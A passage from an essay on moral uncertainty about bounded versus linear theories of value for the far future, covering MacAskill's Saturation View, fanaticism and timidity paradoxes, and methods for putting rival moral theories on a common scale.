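| Credence that the cap exceeds x star systems | Expected value of the reachable universe | Star systems needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls evenly with each order of magnitude up to 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 1/x | 52 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1/x² | 2 | 1 |

At 1/x, every order of magnitude adds the same amount. Only a faster decline makes the common-sense utopia mostly great. In the last row, she would need to be 99.9999% sure that the cap is no higher than a thousand star systems, which is a lot of confidence when her main evidence is an intuition about one choice.

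The assumption that the views agree below their caps again matters a lot. If every view instead gives its own cap a value of 1, the person with the even spread up to 10²² needs only about 4 × 10¹⁰ star systems for a mostly-great future, which is fewer than one large galaxy contains.

### The Saturation View

An intuition about gambles gives little guidance about where a bound should be. William MacAskill has proposed a view on which the bound comes from the variety of possible experience. Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft published in April 2026, grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It begins with the objection that nearly all existing theories imply that the best future is a monoculture, with as many copies as physics allows of the experience that has the most welfare per unit of resources. MacAskill thinks a world of varied, excellent lives would be better,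 even if each life were slightly less good.

On the Saturation View, types of experience form a landscape in which similar types lie close together. Each good experience lights up its own type and the types around it. The more welfare there already is near some point, the less another similar experience adds to the brightness there. The value of all the good experiences in a world is

∫ C(t) φ(I(t)) dμ(t)

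Here I(t) is the welfare at and near type t, and φ is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. C(t) is the most value type t can contribute, and μ measures the size of regions of the landscape. By default, a matching integral for bad experiences counts against the first. The bound is the integral of C over the whole landscape, which MacAskill assumes to be finite.

A toy version has nine cells in a three-by-three grid, with φ(I) = I/(I + 1). Experiences of a type in the middle of an edge spread their welfare evenly over six cells. Copies with a total welfare of 54 give each of these cells a brightness of 0.9, so the world's value is 5.4. A hundred times as many copies raise it to only 5.99. No number of copies can reach 6, while a varied world can come close to 9.

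MacAskill doesn't say how much of the reachable universe is needed to approach the bound, but we can make a rough estimate from some of the draft's illustrative numbers. If no single experience can light up more than a fraction τ of the landscape, lighting all of it takes at least about 1/τ experiences. MacAskill suggests that approaching the bound would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so we can set 1/τ at 10²⁴. If an experience lasts one second, the hundred billion people in the common-sense utopia would have 10²⁴ experiences in about 300,000 years. A single solar system could therefore, in principle, touch every region of the landscape if its people's experiences were varied enough.

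However, touching a region is much easier than filling it. In one example, MacAskill supposes that a type needs 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to its limit. Reaching half the bound would then take about 10⁶⁰ experiences. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that a space-settling civilization of digital minds could support 10⁵⁴ years of human-like experience, or 3 × 10⁶¹ seconds. Reaching half the bound would use about 3% of that. If each type needed a hundred times as many copies, half the bound would be out of reach, and the view would be close to linear across very different futures, as long as they were varied enough. How close the Saturation View is to linear at these scales therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows how to set.

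Its bound is also universe-wide, so experiences elsewhere take up room in the landscape. In an infinite universe, other civilizations may already have filled every region, so nothing we did could add any value. MacAskill considers accepting this but leans towards measuring intensity with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitesimals. One more good experience would then always add value, but only an infinitesimal amount if the landscape were already full. In a weighted average across views, an infinitesimal gain could break ties between options but could never outweigh an ordinary difference on another view.

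This dependence on distant lives is the basis of the *separability* objection. A view is separable if adding the same unaffected people to two outcomes never changes which is better. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears discuss a well-known version in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, the Egyptology objection, according to which the value of creating a life today should not depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. On the Saturation View, it can depend on this if enough of the Egyptians' experiences resembled those in the new life.

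MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to give up separability, because variety consists in how experiences differ from one another. He also argues that the violations of separability are mild. The values of populations whose experiences fall in separate regions add together, so aliens affect the value of adding experiences like ours only if their experiences are similar. Value can also grow almost linearly until near-copies become very numerous. MacAskill finds it natural to think that if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, creating something new would be more valuable than creating another replica.

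This reply is persuasive for everyday choices but less so for the very large futures at issue here, where there could be enough near-copies for the curve to bend. It is also weaker for suffering. If enough similar torture already exists, the view implies that another victim's torture makes the world hardly any worse. MacAskill considers the difficulty with very bad worlds the strongest argument against the view.

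## Whether any credence in unbounded value brings back fanaticism

Many people accept a bounded view, despite such difficulties, because it lets them refuse fanatical gambles. Refusing them causes problems even for someone certain that value is bounded, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who is unsure may not be able to refuse them.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the years on the ticket by ten and the probability that it works by 0.999, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

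Any theory of how to rank such tickets has at least one of three features:

- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism: some ticket that almost certainly fails is better than the sure year.
- Timidity: at some point, no finite increase in the payoff makes up for even a tiny drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: every ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

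Under expected value theory, a bounded view is timid. Suppose the devil offers star systems instead of years, and the person values them on the exponential curve with a saturation scale of one system. She swaps one system for a 99.9% chance of ten, then refuses the next trade even if it offers a trillion. Ten systems already have 99.995% of the greatest possible value, so a larger prize adds too little to make up for the extra risk.

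Timidity looks worse in other cases. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organizers change it so that 99% of wins save ten times as many people and the other 1% save only 999. That seems a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the lives saved by the 99% by ten again, and the 1% save one person fewer. After a thousand changes in total, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. For some numbers like these, a timid theory implies that the final raffle is no better than the original, so at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

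Timidity also makes distant events matter even more than the Egyptology objection suggests. Suppose there is a small chance that a galaxy beyond our influence will contain a million happy people. We can fund either a large project or a small one. The large project adds a million trillion happy people here if the distant million exist. The small project adds a million here in a much rarer case where the distant million do not exist. The large project is a trillion times as likely to add people, and it would add a trillion times as many. But the small project slightly raises the chance that at least a million happy people exist anywhere, while the large project only adds people to a world that already has a million. With suitable numbers, a timid theory does not rank the large project higher.

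Bounded views can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was happy too, but can't completely rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. Its citizens can choose an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are accurate, or one that modestly benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the records are accurate, a bounded view of the whole universe's value, including the past, places that value so close to its upper limit that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The view can therefore favor the second option, even though it almost certainly helps nobody.

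Rejecting transitivity avoids the choice between recklessness and timidity, but it is hard to see how a series of improvements could fail to leave someone better off. It also removes the value functions used in every formula so far, since transitivity is one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept non-transitivity, though they think becoming more confident in it is a fair reaction to their paradox.

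The main problems with fanaticism, apart from accepting a near-certain loss, involve infinite payoffs and gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Someone could reasonably judge these problems to be worse than those of timidity, but she would probably not be certain of that.

### From unanimity to a weighted sum

Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who divides her credence among several theories of value, and they make three assumptions:

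1. Each theory ranks prospects by expected utility, with its own utility function uᵢ.
2. Her own preferences also rank prospects by expected utility, with some utility function u.
3. If every theory in which she has credence ranks A at least as high as B, she does not prefer B. If one of them also ranks A strictly higher, she prefers A.

The third is the *Pareto assumption*, which amounts to respecting unanimity among the theories. The argument needs only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes.

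A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 then gives the form of her utility function:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight αᵢ is positive. Harsanyi had in mind a social planner who respects the unanimous preferences of a group of people. Here, moral theories take the place of the people.

In outline, the argument starts from the Pareto assumption, which makes her indifferent between two prospects whenever every theory is. Her utility for a prospect can therefore depend only on the utilities that the theories assign to it. By the first assumption, each theory's utility for a coin toss between two prospects is the average of its utilities for the two. By the second, the same is true of her utility. Her utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The strict half of the Pareto assumption makes the weights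 positive, because otherwise she could ignore or oppose a theory's preference when no other theory disagreed.

For someone unsure between a linear view and a bounded one, the sum is

u(x) = ax + b(1 − exp(−x/s))

with a and b both positive. The first term has no ceiling, so u has none either, and she is a fanatic. Suppose she can have x₀ star systems for certain or a prize with probability q. The gamble is better whenever the prize exceeds (x₀ + b/a)/q systems, and that number is finite however small q and a may be.

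The weights in this argument come from her own preferences, so it doesn't require an intertheoretic comparison. This makes its conclusion much harder to avoid than the swamping results, which depend on a choice of unit.

Beckstead and Thomas note that theories could cancel out if one counted the same payoff as bad without limit, but this cannot happen between a linear and a bounded view if more flourishing is better on both. They add that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the probabilities of outcomes do not depend on which moral theory is true. Otherwise, the theories might agree on an option only because each uses different probabilities.

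### The size of the weights

The theorem implies that a > 0, but it does not fix the size of a or require it to equal her credence in the linear view. The ratio b/a determines which real choices the linear view controls.

The person in the earlier example has 1% credence in the linear view and a saturation scale of one star system, and she can have either the common-sense utopia for certain or a 0.001% chance of something bigger. If she sets her weights by assuming that the views agree on the value of the first small unit of good, she will take the gamble for a prize of about 6.4 million well-used star systems, far fewer than the Milky Way contains. If she assumes instead that they agree on the value of the whole reachable universe, the prize must be about 6.3 million times everything within reach. Both sets of weights satisfy all three assumptions and make her a fanatic, but with the second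 she will never face a gamble at these odds that she would prefer to the utopia.

The proof therefore establishes fanaticism only as payoffs grow without limit. It does not show that the linear view determines choices about finite cosmic resources, or how much of the reachable universe a mostly-great future requires.

The theorem applies only if the weights stay fixed from one choice to the next, because someone who resets them whenever her options change has no single utility function. Gustafsson points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that some procedures that reset the weights, including variance normalization, can sometimes recommend a sequence of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite sequence according to every theory in which the person has any credence.

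### Excluding unbounded theories

Baker considers whether someone who follows MEC could avoid fanaticism by insisting that every moral theory has bounded choiceworthiness. This works only if they give zero credence to every unbounded theory, but at least one, a consequentialism based on the Total View, is a serious candidate. Constructing a rival consequentialism whose choiceworthiness levels off gives them another bounded theory to consider, but no reason to give the unbounded one zero credence.

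A defender of bounds could try to rule out unbounded theories. Some decision theorists hold that a rational person's utility function must be bounded. If they are right, and a moral theory's choiceworthiness function is the utility function people should adopt according to that theory, then no acceptable moral theory is unbounded. Baker replies that it seems perfectly rational to value happy days equally, however many one already has, and to be risk-neutral in pursuing them. The argument works only if we are certain that unbounded utility is irrational, and Baker's reply makes that certainty hard to justify, even though it doesn't prove that unbounded utility is rational.

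*Knowledge-first decision theory* offers another way to exclude them. It lets a decision-maker ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if she gives it some credence. She presumably knows that the stranger in Pascal's Mugging has no godlike powers, so she can keep her wallet. Baker doubts that anyone has similar knowledge about high-stakes moral theories, such as absolutist theories and the longtermist view that the huge number of future people makes many present choices extremely important.

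There is an especially strong case for giving the linear view some credence. As Greaves and Ord point out, every alternative to the Total View faces difficulties, so anyone who claims to know that the Total View is false needs a better reason than disliking its conclusions about gambles.

Baker also appeals to *amplifications*, theories that agree with a familiar theory about what to do but multiply everything at stake by some number. We cannot tell which amplification is correct by examining cases, since they all give the same verdicts. Knowledge also seems to require a margin for error. Someone who glances at a hall of exactly fifty people does not know that it holds at least fifty, because she would have thought the same if it held forty-nine. Similarly, if multiplying the stakes by k is just enough to make a theory fanatical, nobody can know that this version is false merely because it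 is fanatical. Someone who rejected it as fanatical would probably also have rejected a version multiplied by slightly less than k as fanatical, even though that version is not.

This argument is weaker than the one from the Total View. It concerns only theories close to the line, so it leaves open whether someone could know that far larger amplifications are false. It also assumes a common scale of choiceworthiness, because without one, multiplying a theory's numbers changes nothing. An amplified bounded view may swamp other theories, but it still levels off at the same saturation scale, so it does not make value linear in the number of star systems.

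### An argument with three options

A shorter argument for the same conclusion uses a chain of comparisons. Suppose you are equally confident that value is bounded and that it is unbounded, and consider three deals:

- A gives you 50,000 units of value, but only if the bounded view is true.
- B gives you 10 billion units, but only if the unbounded view is true.
- C also pays out only if the unbounded view is true, and then gives you infinite value with a probability of one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰).

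Option A gives an even chance of a substantial good on the bounded view. Option B seems better because it gives the same chance of far more value. Option C gives a minuscule chance of infinite value, and only on the unbounded view. C is better than B if, on the unbounded view, any chance of infinite value outweighs a finite amount. By transitivity, C is then better than A, so a minuscule chance that pays out only on the unbounded view outweighs an even chance of a substantial good on the bounded one.

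Comparing A with B assumes that a unit of value is the same size on both views. Suppose A provides a common-sense utopia and B provides 10 billion well-used star systems. If both views assign the same value to the first small unit of good, B is worth 10 billion and A is worth 0.63. If they instead assign the same value to the reachable universe, B is worth 10⁻¹² and A is still worth 0.63, so A is better and the first step in the chain fails.

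A defender can reply that the argument needs only one case in which something on the unbounded view clearly matters more than something on the bounded view, not a common unit for the two views. For example, creating 10 trillion happy people if value is unbounded might clearly matter more than creating 10,000 if value is bounded. But this is still an intertheoretic comparison, and anyone who matches the views at the scale of the universe will reject it.

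The reply is more successful if the number in B can be as large as we like. Given any fixed positive exchange rate, some number of people on the unbounded view outweighs 10,000 on the bounded one. Only someone who thinks no such number exists, perhaps because the two views are wholly incomparable, can still resist the argument. The argument then reaches the same limiting conclusion as the Harsanyi-based proof, though its assumptions are less explicit. To support the stronger claim that people should mostly act as fanatics, it needs infinite value, which raises its own problems.

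### Gambles without a finite average

In the *St Petersburg gamble*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the prize is 2ⁿ units of good, here well-used star systems. Each possible n adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ, or one system, to the expected number of systems, which is therefore infinite. Any positive weight on the linear view makes the combined expected utility infinite too, because the bounded part is finite (at most b) and cannot offset it.

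The person with the combined view therefore prefers the gamble to any finite prize, including every prize it could yield. If she played and won a billion systems, she would give them up to play again. This conflicts with *prospect-outcome dominance*, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. On her view, the St Petersburg gamble is better than each of its own outcomes, so the principle implies that it is better than itself, which is impossible.

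Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not depend on expected utility theory. For any payoff x₀, a fanatic thinks there is some x₁ such that a half chance of x₁ is better than getting x₀ for certain, some x₂ such that a quarter chance of x₂ is better than getting x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is then better than each of its outcomes. To avoid this result, a fanatic would have to reject the even more compelling principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens.

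St Petersburg gambles also weaken one objection to timidity. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) uses them to show that distant events can matter whether or not one is timid. Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, which happens on toss n, and tosses a separate bonus coin.

| Lottery | Happy lives if the bonus coin lands heads | Happy lives if the bonus coin lands tails |
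|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 2ⁿ |

X and Y each have a half chance of one life, a quarter chance of three, an eighth chance of seven, and so on. W has the same chances of two, four, eight, and so on, so it stochastically dominates both. Suppose X happens here and Y happens in a distant galaxy. If what happens far away never affected the ranking of local lotteries, replacing X with W would be an improvement, and so would replacing Y with W. Yet two copies of W produce the same total as X and Y in every outcome.

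The distant-galaxy objection to timidity could rely on the narrower principle that distant lives are irrelevant when every lottery has only finitely many outcomes. Russell shows that this principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, but asks what could justify it without equally justifying the unrestricted principle.

Fanatics also face a conflict between their present preferences and the preferences they know they will have. Suppose one of two independent St Petersburg gambles pays slightly more than the other. Before any coin is tossed, the higher-paying gamble is better. But once its result is known, whatever it is, a fanatic would rather have the other gamble, which is still undecided. Russell proves that stochastic dominance and a principle forbidding this conflict together imply that fanaticism is false.

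The linear part can also prevent the combined view from ranking options. In the *Pasadena game*, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The terms of the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …, and adding them in different orders can give any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any prospect with a positive chance of playing it. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* argues that the evidence plausibly supports a similarly ill-behaved distribution for the actual value of the future. If so, plain expected value theory cannot rank any real option above another on an additive, risk-neutral view. A weighted sum that includes such a view is also undefined, however small the view's weight. Wilkinson thinks a strong enough extension of expected value theory might fix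 this.

### Infinite payoffs

Fanaticism about finite payoffs leads almost immediately to what Beckstead and Thomas call *infinity obsession*, a preference for any positive chance of an infinite payoff over any finite good. Given any guaranteed finite payoff and any positive probability, a fanatic already prefers that probability of some larger finite payoff, and the same probability of an infinite payoff is better still.

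Beckstead and Thomas show how this could go wrong by imagining a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can use its resources to build a finite utopia or to search for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and would continue until they were completely certain it was hopeless.

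Present choices might change less. A civilization that survives and flourishes is also well placed to discover infinite goods, if there are any, so the same actions may often serve both finite and infinite value. The reasons for those actions would still change. The main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and lung cancer would be a relatively minor concern.

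Opposing infinities cause a further problem for MEC. Baker points out that many people have some credence in one theory that makes a given option infinitely good and some in another that makes it infinitely bad. The option's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined.

Better mathematics can solve part of this problem. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns hyperreal values to sums that standard mathematics treats simply as infinite. The value of a St Petersburg gamble is then roughly log₂ω, where ω is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …. A half chance of the gamble is worth half as much, so the two are no longer equal in value. Ord argues that this undermines a common reason for bounding utility, since infinite expected values no longer prevent comparisons.

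This approach does not remove the obsession with infinite value. Log₂ω is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, so any positive real probability of a payoff worth ω is better than every gamble with only finite prizes. Ord accepts that this violates continuity, because some alternatives do seem to be worth infinitely more than others. Someone who adopted a bounded view to avoid such preferences will not be helped much by a consistent way to calculate them.

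### Ways out

A person with some credence in the linear view has to reject one of the proof's assumptions or accept its conclusion.

One way to reject the Pareto assumption is for an agent to follow only the theory in which she has most credence. Gustafsson finds that this rule, too, can recommend sequences of choices that every theory ranks below the alternative. A milder change is to drop only the strict half of the assumption, which allows her to give the linear view zero weight. She would then be indifferent whenever the bounded view was, even if the linear view strongly favored one option. Her credence in the linear view would therefore never affect what she does, although the indifference seems a small problem in any single case.

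*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) proposes that a person weigh how much she would desire each option if a given theory were true, instead of using the theory's own numbers. Even supposing that the linear view is true, she might not want a second galaxy as much as the first. If her desires level off like this, a weighted sum of them is bounded, and she can refuse fanatical gambles.

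This also breaks with the Pareto assumption. Even if she were certain of the linear view, she could refuse a gamble that ranks higher on that view. Makins defends such choices as instrumentally rational, in that they suit the person's own ends, but allows that others may criticize them morally. The proposal offers little to someone who wants to do whatever is morally best, because her desires would follow the linear view's numbers and the swamping would return. Makins replies that extreme choices are not so troubling for a person who has such extreme desires.

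Another response is to deny that expected utility theory applies across moral theories. For example, someone uncertain between the two views could follow the bounded view and use the linear view only to break ties. This satisfies the Pareto assumption in full and avoids fanaticism, but it violates continuity, because no gain on the linear view could make up for the slightest loss on the bounded one. It also requires a reason to put the bounded view first. Rules that bound the utility of choiceworthiness itself are less drastic, although Baker objects that people should be uncertain about those rules too.

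Rejecting expected utility across theories also weakens the original case for MEC, which rests on treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. Anyone who accepts expected utility theory for factual uncertainty needs to explain why it fails for moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas leave open whether their argument shows that rational people should be reckless or that this approach to moral uncertainty is mistaken.

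Accepting the result is easier to defend than it first appears, because intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable and, in practice, people have good reason to suspect a trick when offered astronomical rewards at tiny odds. A low weight on the linear view can also prevent fanaticism in every choice with finite payoffs that anyone will face, but no positive weight is low enough to prevent it when payoffs are infinite. Baker warns that a person who accepted fanaticism would have to make research into high-stakes theories her top priority, which would lead her out of philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. To avoid this while keeping a positive weight on the linear view, she would have to rule out infinite payoffs entirely or adopt a rule that sets them aside.

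## Whether bounded and linear views can share a common scale

How much weight a person should give the linear view depends on how a unit of value on that view compares with a unit on the bounded one. Suppose she thinks a happy life matters equally on both views. It is not obvious what could make that true. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method does not help, because no view's own ranking of gambles compares "a happy life, if value is linear" with "a happy life, if value is bounded".

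To find a fact that would put the two views on a common scale, some philosophers look to principles that the views share. Others appeal to a scale of value that exists independently of any view, or to what a person should do when she is unsure which view is right. Sceptics think there is no such fact.

### Where the views might agree

An *anchor* is a difference in value that we take to be the same size on both views. One candidate is a small improvement to the world as it is now. MacAskill and colleagues support anchors of this kind with the example of two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. Human welfare matters equally on both, as it does on Susan's two theories of chimpanzee welfare. Similarly, someone who doubts that the billionth galaxy adds any value may be certain how much curing a neighbor's migraine matters.

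This anchor favors the linear view, more or less strongly depending on how good the world already is. Suppose that the bounded view follows the exponential curve, with a ceiling of 1 and a saturation scale of one star system, and that 10²² star systems are within reach.

| The views agree about the value of | Value of the whole reachable universe on the linear view |
|---|---|
| A small addition to an empty world | 10²² |
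| A small addition to a world with 10 well-used star systems | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| A small addition to a world with 50 well-used star systems | 2 |
| The whole reachable universe | 1 |

By the third row, the linear view has lost nearly all of its advantage. If the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, we are near the start of the curve and the first row is roughly right. If the past and other civilizations also count towards the bound, we could be much further along the curve.

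MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem in comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more to people who are worse off. They suppose that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length in years. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are then worth √25 − √16, or 1, to a prioritarian and 9 to a utilitarian. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian value falls to about 0.54, while the utilitarian value is still 9. One prioritarian unit therefore equals nine utilitarian units if the theories are scaled to give the teenager's extra years the same value, but about 16.5 if they are scaled to match on the older person's.

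Suffering could also provide a common scale, at least if the bounded view limits how good a world can be but not how bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful lower bound implausible because, if goods and bads count separately, it could be right to add any amount of suffering to a world already near that bound for the sake of a small good. Without a lower bound, the bounded view treats choices between amounts of suffering exactly as the linear view does, so it is natural to suppose that a year of torture is equally bad on both.

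With this anchor, preventing suffering matters equally on both views, but creating flourishing matters far more on the linear view. Consider a person with 1% credence in the linear view, on which an amount of flourishing can cancel an equal amount of suffering. She can choose extinction or a gamble between a flourishing universe and an equally large universe of suffering. The suffering counts in full on both views, but the flourishing counts for almost nothing on the bounded view. The gamble is therefore better than extinction only if the flourishing universe is about 100 times as likely as the universe of suffering.

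The remaining candidate for an anchor is the whole range from extinction to the best feasible future. It appeals as fair because neither view can dominate just because it assigns higher stakes. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of this for the options in a single choice, and compared it to counting voters equally however strongly they feel. In choices about very large futures, this anchor favors the bounded view.

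Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this anchor makes the exchange rate depend on cosmology. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it absurd that someone using this anchor would then have had to cut the linear view's weight in familiar choices by a factor of more than a billion, although nothing about those choices had changed.

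Equal ranges also distort simpler comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues imagine 100 humans and 800 animals. One theory counts only the humans, and the other also counts each animal as half a human. The humans are worth 100 on both theories, but the whole population is worth 100 on the first and 500 on the second. Giving the theories equal ranges cuts the value of the humans on the second theory to 20, so human lives matter less simply because animals matter too. Statistical methods such as equalizing variance are also meant to be fair to each theory, but they don't depend only on the best and worst futures.

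### The pairwise chain

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest building a common scale one pair of views at a time. They apply this to the person with equal credence in three utilitarian views: the linear view, a view with an upper bound on value but no lower bound, and a view with both bounds.

One way to put the linear view and the ceiling-only view on a common scale is to suppose that a given amount of suffering is equally bad on both, since both count suffering in proportion to its amount. If the ceiling were lowered until flourishing counted for almost nothing, the ceiling-only view would be close to strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering matters. This supports the supposition, because a utilitarian and a strict negative utilitarian plausibly agree about how bad suffering is.

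They then match the two bounded views on the distance from zero to the ceiling. Any reason for putting the ceiling in a particular place would apply equally to both. Applied to the illustrative numbers in their example, these two steps give the following scale:

| | Linear view | Ceiling only | Ceiling and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
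| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −10,000 | −1 |

The average value of the utopia is now 0.87 and that of the best feasible future is 3,334, so the utopia achieves 0.026% of the best feasible value, compared with 53% when the person matched the views on their whole range. The linear column would be even more extreme if the utopia were one star system out of 10²² instead of one part in 10,000.

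The linear view and the ceiling-only view agree about suffering only in worlds where it outweighs flourishing, because the ceiling-only view in this example subtracts bads from goods and applies its curve to the difference. If a world already contains ten flourishing star systems and the saturation scale is one, adding a star system of suffering lowers the world's value by only 0.00008, compared with 1 in an empty world. A view that counted goods and bads separately would avoid this problem.

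Lowering the ceiling also leaves open what happens to the value of a small good. Here are two curves that level off:

v(x) = s(1 − exp(−x/s))

v(x) = c(1 − exp(−x))

On the first curve, a lower s makes value level off sooner, but the first happy life is worth as much as before. On the second, a lower c makes every life worth less, including the first. Lowering either one eventually leads to strict negative utilitarianism without changing how bad suffering is, so agreement about suffering does not determine what a small good is worth on the bounded view. That depends on how the view trades small goods against small bads. If a pleasant afternoon just makes up for the same headache on both views, matching them on suffering gives the same scale as matching them on the first small good.

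Raising the ceiling gives a reason to prefer the first curve. As s grows, s(1 − exp(−x/s)) approaches x, which is the linear view. If we instead keep the ceiling at 1 and let value level off later and later, the value of any particular future shrinks towards zero. Someone who kept discovering that more was worth having would then care less and less about everything she could achieve.

However, a fixed ceiling does suit some bounded views, such as the view that what matters is the share of all worthwhile ways of life that a civilization realizes. On that view, discovering more worthwhile ways of life makes each one a smaller share of the total. So whether moving the bound changes the value of a small good depends on why there is a bound.

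The match between the two bounded views seems more secure, because they give the same ranking of the futures that are better than extinction. Matching them on the worst feasible future instead would make the utopia 10,000 times as valuable on the view with a floor as on the other, only because the disvalue of suffering levels off on that view. But two theories can rank everything alike and still differ in how much is at stake. The chain also assumes that comparability is transitive, which Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, finds plausible but does not argue for.

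Moorhouse and MacAskill draw only tentative conclusions from the chain. One is that, on the most plausible methods, the linear view has more at stake than either bounded view in choices among futures better than extinction.

### Comparing theories with shared principles

Tarsney's proposal is deliberately modest. It compares theories only where they share enough content to give a basis for comparison. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure is valuable and unsure whether beauty is valuable too. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in one that values both. Let a unit of beauty be the amount that equals one unit of pleasure on the second theory. If she has no doubts about the value of pleasure itself, the expected value of an option is

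pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

Two theories can also be compared through a third. For example, a theory that values only pleasure and one that values only knowledge become comparable if Clara has some credence in a theory that values both. Tarsney calls a group of theories that are comparable in this way a *comparability class*.

Two theories that value the same good may still lack a common scale. Clara might think that if the first theory is true, pleasure has value independently of anyone's attitudes, but that if the second is true, morality depends only on what people happen to care about. In that case, Tarsney sees no obvious reason to suppose that pleasure has the same value on both theories.

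Under this approach, the comparison between bounded and linear views depends on why value levels off. Someone might believe that a life loses value only when too many others resemble it. She could then say that the first flourishing lives have the same value on both views and only the later, repetitive ones differ, so it would be reasonable for her to match the two views on small additions. If value levels off for no further reason, the content the views share does not favor any particular anchor for the common scale.

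Tarsney suggests that rough comparisons may still be possible in such cases. In one example, Simone is unsure between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below a well-being threshold. Even if nothing explains the double weight, it seems plausible that these people's interests matter at least as much on the second theory as on utilitarianism, and that better-off people's interests matter no more. Worse-off people's interests then count between one and two times as much on the second theory as on utilitarianism, which is precise enough to settle many choices.

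The same reasoning settles very little between bounded and linear views. Suppose the first star system is worth at least as much on the bounded view as on the linear view, and the last is worth at most as much. If the saturation scale is one star system, the first could then be worth anywhere from 1 to exp(10²²) times as much on the bounded view as on the linear view. Every row of the earlier table is consistent with that range.

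MacAskill and colleagues have a different objection. They imagine someone with credence in three theories, on which the exchange rates are:

- one unit of pleasure for one of knowledge
- one unit of knowledge for one of beauty
- one unit of beauty for two of pleasure

If each good keeps its value from one theory to the next, these rates are inconsistent. Tarsney's full account avoids the inconsistency by requiring the person to have some belief that explains why a good's value differs between theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the person needs some belief about how the theories compare, which a sceptic denies.

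### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues argue that there is a scale of choiceworthiness that doesn't belong to any particular theory. They compare it to mass. On one account, an object's mass is only a matter of how it compares with other objects, such as being twice as heavy as a certain brick. On another, which they call absolutism, each object has a mass of its own, and those masses explain the comparisons. If absolutism is true, it makes sense to suppose that a world could be just like ours except that everything is twice as massive.

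They propose that options likewise have their own degrees of choiceworthiness. A happy life matters equally on the linear and bounded views if adding it to an option's outcome would raise the option's choiceworthiness by the same amount whichever view were true. This explains how a comparison could be true, but not which comparisons are true.

A universal scale also makes sense of amplifications, theories that differ only in how much is at stake. For example, Sophie believes that everyone's welfare matters but that her family's matters more. She then comes to think that everyone matters equally. She might decide that family ties add nothing, so her relatives matter less than she thought, or that everyone is her kin, so strangers matter more. Both changes leave her a utilitarian, but more is at stake after the second. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that disappointment would be a fitting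 response to the first and wonder to the second.

Someone who gives up a bounded view for a linear one faces a similar choice. She might conclude that later galaxies are as valuable as she thought the first was, or that the first was only ever a tiny part of what matters. Vastly more is at stake under the first conclusion than under the second.

On this account, asking how the two views compare amounts to asking how much credence each amplification should have. To answer that, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases, together with a preference for changing one's beliefs as little as possible. For example, one should give very little credence to a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does on utilitarianism.

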